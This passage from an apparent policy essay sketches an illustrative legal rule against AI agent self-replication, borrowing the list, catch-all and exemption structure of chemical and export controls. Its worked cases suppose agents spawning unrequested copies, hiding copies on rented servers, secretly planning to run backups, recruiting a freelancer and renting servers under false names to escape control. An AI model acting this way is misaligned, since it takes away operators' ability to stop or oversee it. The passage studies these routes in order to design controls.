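Verma (2026) warns in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection has fallen behind what AI can do. This is a good reason to start with limits that inspectors can check using existing records, such as bills and server lists, and add more ambitious limits as detection tools improve.

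### A list, a catch-all and exemptions

The Chemical Weapons Convention and American export control combine a list with a catch-all and exemptions. The list covers known dangers and lets inspectors check most cases without asking about anyone's motives. The catch-all covers dangers the drafters didn't foresee, but officials have to prove more to use it. Exemptions let ordinary work continue. In 2025, for example, Britain licensed 11 organisations to hold the most tightly controlled chemicals. It also exempts some others from licensing, in order to protect human safety and support medical research.

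A rule on replication could have the same structure. The following version is only an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

**List.** An operator breaks the rule if its agent has:

- a copy running outside the operator's declared boundary
- a copy running on a machine whose owner hasn't agreed
- unreleased weights stored anywhere the operator hasn't listed for storage

A place can be inside the boundary only if the operator can stop any copy there within 15 minutes without outside help.

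Under the catch-all rule, nobody may deploy or assist an agent if they know, or are aware of a high probability, that it will create a copy its operator can't stop, whatever method it uses.

The list doesn't apply to a security test if the operator and the machine's owner have agreed in writing and the register has a temporary entry. It also doesn't apply to weights that someone entitled to publish them has decided to release. In an emergency, a named person may approve a new location before the copy starts and complete the paperwork within an hour.

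If a copy breaches the list, the company must suspend it, preserve the evidence and report the breach within 24 hours. The company must pay a fine even if it didn't know about the breach, unless the safe harbour applies. Breaches of the catch-all can lead to prison, but prosecutors must prove knowledge.

| Case | What the rule says | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: extra copies in the company's cluster | Inside the boundary, with the owner's agreement | Nothing, up to the number the company has approved |
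| B: nightly backup to a second account | Allowed if the account is listed for storage | Nothing, unless someone starts a copy there |
| C: unrequested new agent on company servers | Not on the list, but missing from the register | The company stops the new agent and corrects the fault |
| D: copy on an outsider's machine during a test | Exempt only with both agreements and a temporary entry | The test continues, or the tester suspends the copy and reports it |
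| E: hidden copy on a rented server | On the list, because the server is outside the boundary | Immediate suspension, then a fine or the safe harbour |

The rule doesn't cover an agent in Case B that secretly plans to run the backup later. Keeping serving programs and powerful chips away from storage sites would make the backup harder to run.

The catch-all might eventually apply if agents kept doing what the one in Case C did. Managers who had seen a dozen unrequested agents would find it hard to deny knowing that one might end up somewhere they couldn't reach.

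The agent in Case E could try to get around the list by persuading a freelancer to rent a server and start the copy in the freelancer's own name, but the catch-all covers this too. Even if the company knew nothing about it, the freelancer would be guilty if he knew that nobody would be able to stop the copy, but not if he honestly thought he was setting up a customer's website.

If the agent in Case E rents the server under a false name, the provider's daily list won't reveal it to the company. The burden of proof helps here, because a provider that receives a complaint about the server could ask the account holder to name a person responsible for it. If nobody answered within an hour, the provider could suspend the server without first proving whose agent was on it. A hobbyist who slept through the message would lose a few hours' work but could get the server back by replying in the morning.
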